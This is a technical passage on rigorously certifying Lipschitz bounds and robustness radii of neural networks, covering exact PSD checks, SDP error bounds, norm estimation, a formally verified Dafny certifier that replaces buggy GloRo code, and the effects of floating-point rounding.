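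A faster exact check uses an approximate factor $R$ of $A$. It computes $R$ in floating-point arithmetic, treats its entries as exact fractions, and calculates $E=A-R^\top R$ without rounding. Since $R^\top R$ is always positive semidefinite, $A$ is positive semidefinite if $E$ is. $E$ is positive semidefinite if each of its diagonal entries is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Factorising a slightly shifted matrix, as in Rump's test, makes the diagonal entries of $E$ large enough to meet this condition. The fractions stay short because the exact steps only multiply and add.

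For the two-weight network, rescaled and with $\hat F=0.999$, one can do the calculation by hand:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1.001\end{bmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\0&0.0316\end{bmatrix}.$$

Since $0.0316^2=0.00099856$, the only nonzero entry of $E$ is $0.00000144$ in the bottom corner. This proves a bound of $10{,}000/\sqrt{0.999}\approx10{,}005$.

### Error bounds for general semidefinite programs

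Jansson, Chaykin and Keil developed a related method for semidefinite programs in general, and the MATLAB package VSDP implements it. It takes the approximate output of an ordinary solver and calculates a rigorous bound on the exact optimal value. Suppose the program minimises $\operatorname{tr}(CX)$ over positive semidefinite $X$ with $\operatorname{tr}(A_jX)=b_j$. For any numbers $y_j$, write $D=C-\sum_jy_jA_j$. Every feasible $X$ then satisfies

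$$\operatorname{tr}(CX)-\sum_jb_jy_j=\operatorname{tr}(DX).$$

If no eigenvalue of $D$ is below $-\varepsilon$ and some optimal $X$ has trace at most $T$, then the optimum is at least $\sum_jb_jy_j-\varepsilon T$. This bound holds even if the solver's $y_j$ violate the constraints, as long as $\varepsilon$ and $T$ are proven limits.

For LipSDP, the unknown $X$ is the dual matrix $Z$, an average over changes in the input and hidden layers. By the slope inequality, the mean squared change in a neuron's output is at most that in its input, so the products of the layers' norms bound the trace of $Z$. The correction for a negative eigenvalue is then the same as before, with $L_i=\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_i\|$.

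The method is more useful for the label-verification programs, which have no formula for recomputing the answer. Each neuron's bounds $l$ and $u$ limit its diagonal entry in the matrix $P$ to $\max(l^2,u^2)$, and adding these limits gives a value for $T$. This works even if the program omits the bounds, because the network's real activations satisfy them anyway. So one could delete the bounds before solving, as Ueda and colleagues recommend, and still use them afterwards to correct the solver's answer.

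Proving a limit on how much better the LipSDP bound could be requires a $Z$ that satisfies its constraints exactly, which in practice means finding a positive definite $Z$. No positive definite $Z$ exists if the network has pruned neurons or neurons with fixed slopes, so these have to be removed first.

### Bounding a norm from above

Closed forms and norm products give the bound directly from a largest eigenvalue or a spectral norm, without using the matrix inequality, so the computed eigenvalue or norm must not be lower than its true value.

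The usual method, power iteration, starts with a random vector $v$, multiplies it repeatedly by $W^\top W$, and takes $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ as the estimate of $\|W\|$. Since $\|W\|$ is the largest such ratio, the estimate can be too low but, apart from rounding, never too high. For the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1 and the starting vector $v=(10^{-6},1)$, the first estimate is 1 to many digits, and after one step it is still only 1.0000005. A program that stops when the estimate changes by no more than $10^{-6}$ would accept a norm of 1, a tenth of the true value. After four steps, the estimate is 9.9995. Random starting vectors rarely give an error this large, but small errors compound when norms are multiplied. If each of ten norms is 1% too low, their product is almost 10% too low.

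Gram iteration approaches the norm from the other side, as *Lipschitz Thinking* points out. It sets $G_0=W$ and $G_{k+1}=G_k^\top G_k$, so the spectral norm is squared at each step. The Frobenius norm $\|G_k\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, and therefore

$$\|W\|\le\|G_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

Stopping early makes the bound looser but leaves it valid. For a $100\times100$ matrix, the result is at most 7.5% too high after five steps and 0.23% too high after ten. The entries of $G_k$ can grow so quickly that, for a matrix with norm 10, they would overflow double precision by the ninth step. A program therefore has to divide by a power of two at each step and record the divisors. Rounding can still push the computed value slightly below the true norm, so the bound needs a small extra allowance.

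One can also take any quick estimate of the norm, raise it slightly to get $s$, and then prove that $\|W\|\le s$. This inequality is equivalent to $s^2I-W^\top W\succeq0$, which one can check with Rump's test.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Code that implements correct mathematics may still contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three serious faults in the reference code for GloRo, Leino and colleagues' method for training networks to have large certified radii. Both GloRo and the replacement presented in the paper use norm products, not SDPs.

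The first fault is a bug in how the GloRo code calculates Lipschitz constants for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with an accuracy of 98.45%, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. After enough repetitions, the code computed far smaller constants. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, roughly seven in eight. Someone could exploit the bug by publishing a network with such weights and advertising its robustness.

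The second fault is that the code certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although the smallest change to the input might break the tie. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs with all scores at zero for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The third fault comes from floating-point arithmetic. For networks with extremely small weights, the code rounded the Lipschitz constant to zero, which made every certified radius infinite.

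Their own certifier is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves that the code meets a formal specification. It works in two stages. The first computes, once for each network and each pair of classes $i$ and $j$, a bound on how fast the gap between the two scores can change:

$$L_{ij}=\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_{N-1}\|\;\|w_j-w_i\|,$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are rows of the last weight matrix. This is never larger than $\sqrt2$ times the norm-product bound for the whole network. The second stage certifies an output at radius $r$ if the winning score exceeds every other score by strictly more than $rL_{ij}$. The strict inequality excludes ties, even if a constant is zero.

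The program stores real numbers as exact fractions, which rules out the third fault in the certifier's own arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues also rejected GloRo's use of power iteration to estimate norms, because it gives no guarantee. Their certifier calculates the norms only once, after training, so it can use a slower method that is always valid. Dafny checks the proof that whenever the program outputs "Certified", no input within the radius changes the predicted class. The specification describes fully connected ReLU networks without biases and assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

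A similar certifier for LipSDP could treat the solver as an untrusted program that supplies the multipliers, $F$ and an approximate factor $R$. The verified part would check that the multipliers are nonnegative, assemble the matrix from the deployed weights, and confirm the factorisation in exact fractions. Its correctness proof would need the slope inequality for the activation function and the short argument that a positive semidefinite matrix implies the bound. The final comparison can avoid square roots, because a margin $m$ certifies the radius $r$ whenever $m^2F>2r^2$.

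### Rounding in the deployed network

All these proofs concern the network as a mathematical function, but a deployed network computes in floating-point arithmetic too, so its outputs change in small jumps. Near a score of 10, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about $10^{-6}$ apart. If two images differ by $10^{-10}$ in one nearly black pixel and their scores round to neighbouring numbers, the output changes about 10,000 times as much as the input. The Lipschitz constant of the function that the deployed network actually computes can therefore be very large, even when the LipSDP bound is small.

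A useful guarantee has to allow for this error separately. Suppose that every computed score is within $\eta$ of the exact one, at the original input and everywhere in the region of interest. If the computed margin is $m$, the exact margin is at least $m-2\eta$. Moving the input by $r$ lowers it by at most $\sqrt2Lr$, and computing the new scores can cost another $2\eta$. The computed label therefore cannot change within

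$$r=\frac{m-4\eta}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With $m=2$, $L=10$ and $\eta=0.001$, the radius falls from 0.1414 to 0.1411. An image with a margin below 0.004 gets no certificate at all.

The hard part is finding a proven value for $\eta$. In single precision, a sum of 784 products can be off by up to $5\times10^{-5}$ times the sum of their absolute values, regardless of the order in which the hardware adds them. If the hardware accumulates the sum in half precision, the worst-case error rises to 62% of the sum of absolute values. Later layers can then magnify the error by as much as their Lipschitz constant, so the networks with the largest bounds also tend to have the largest guaranteed $\eta$. Actual errors are usually far smaller because most of the individual rounding errors cancel, but this cancellation is not guaranteed.

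Many deployed networks also store their weights with fewer bits than during training. This changes the function, so a certificate for the original weights no longer applies, but solving the SDP again is usually unnecessary. If the weights have changed only slightly, the old multipliers should still be nearly optimal, so one can recompute $F$ from them and the rounded weights, then repeat the Cholesky test.
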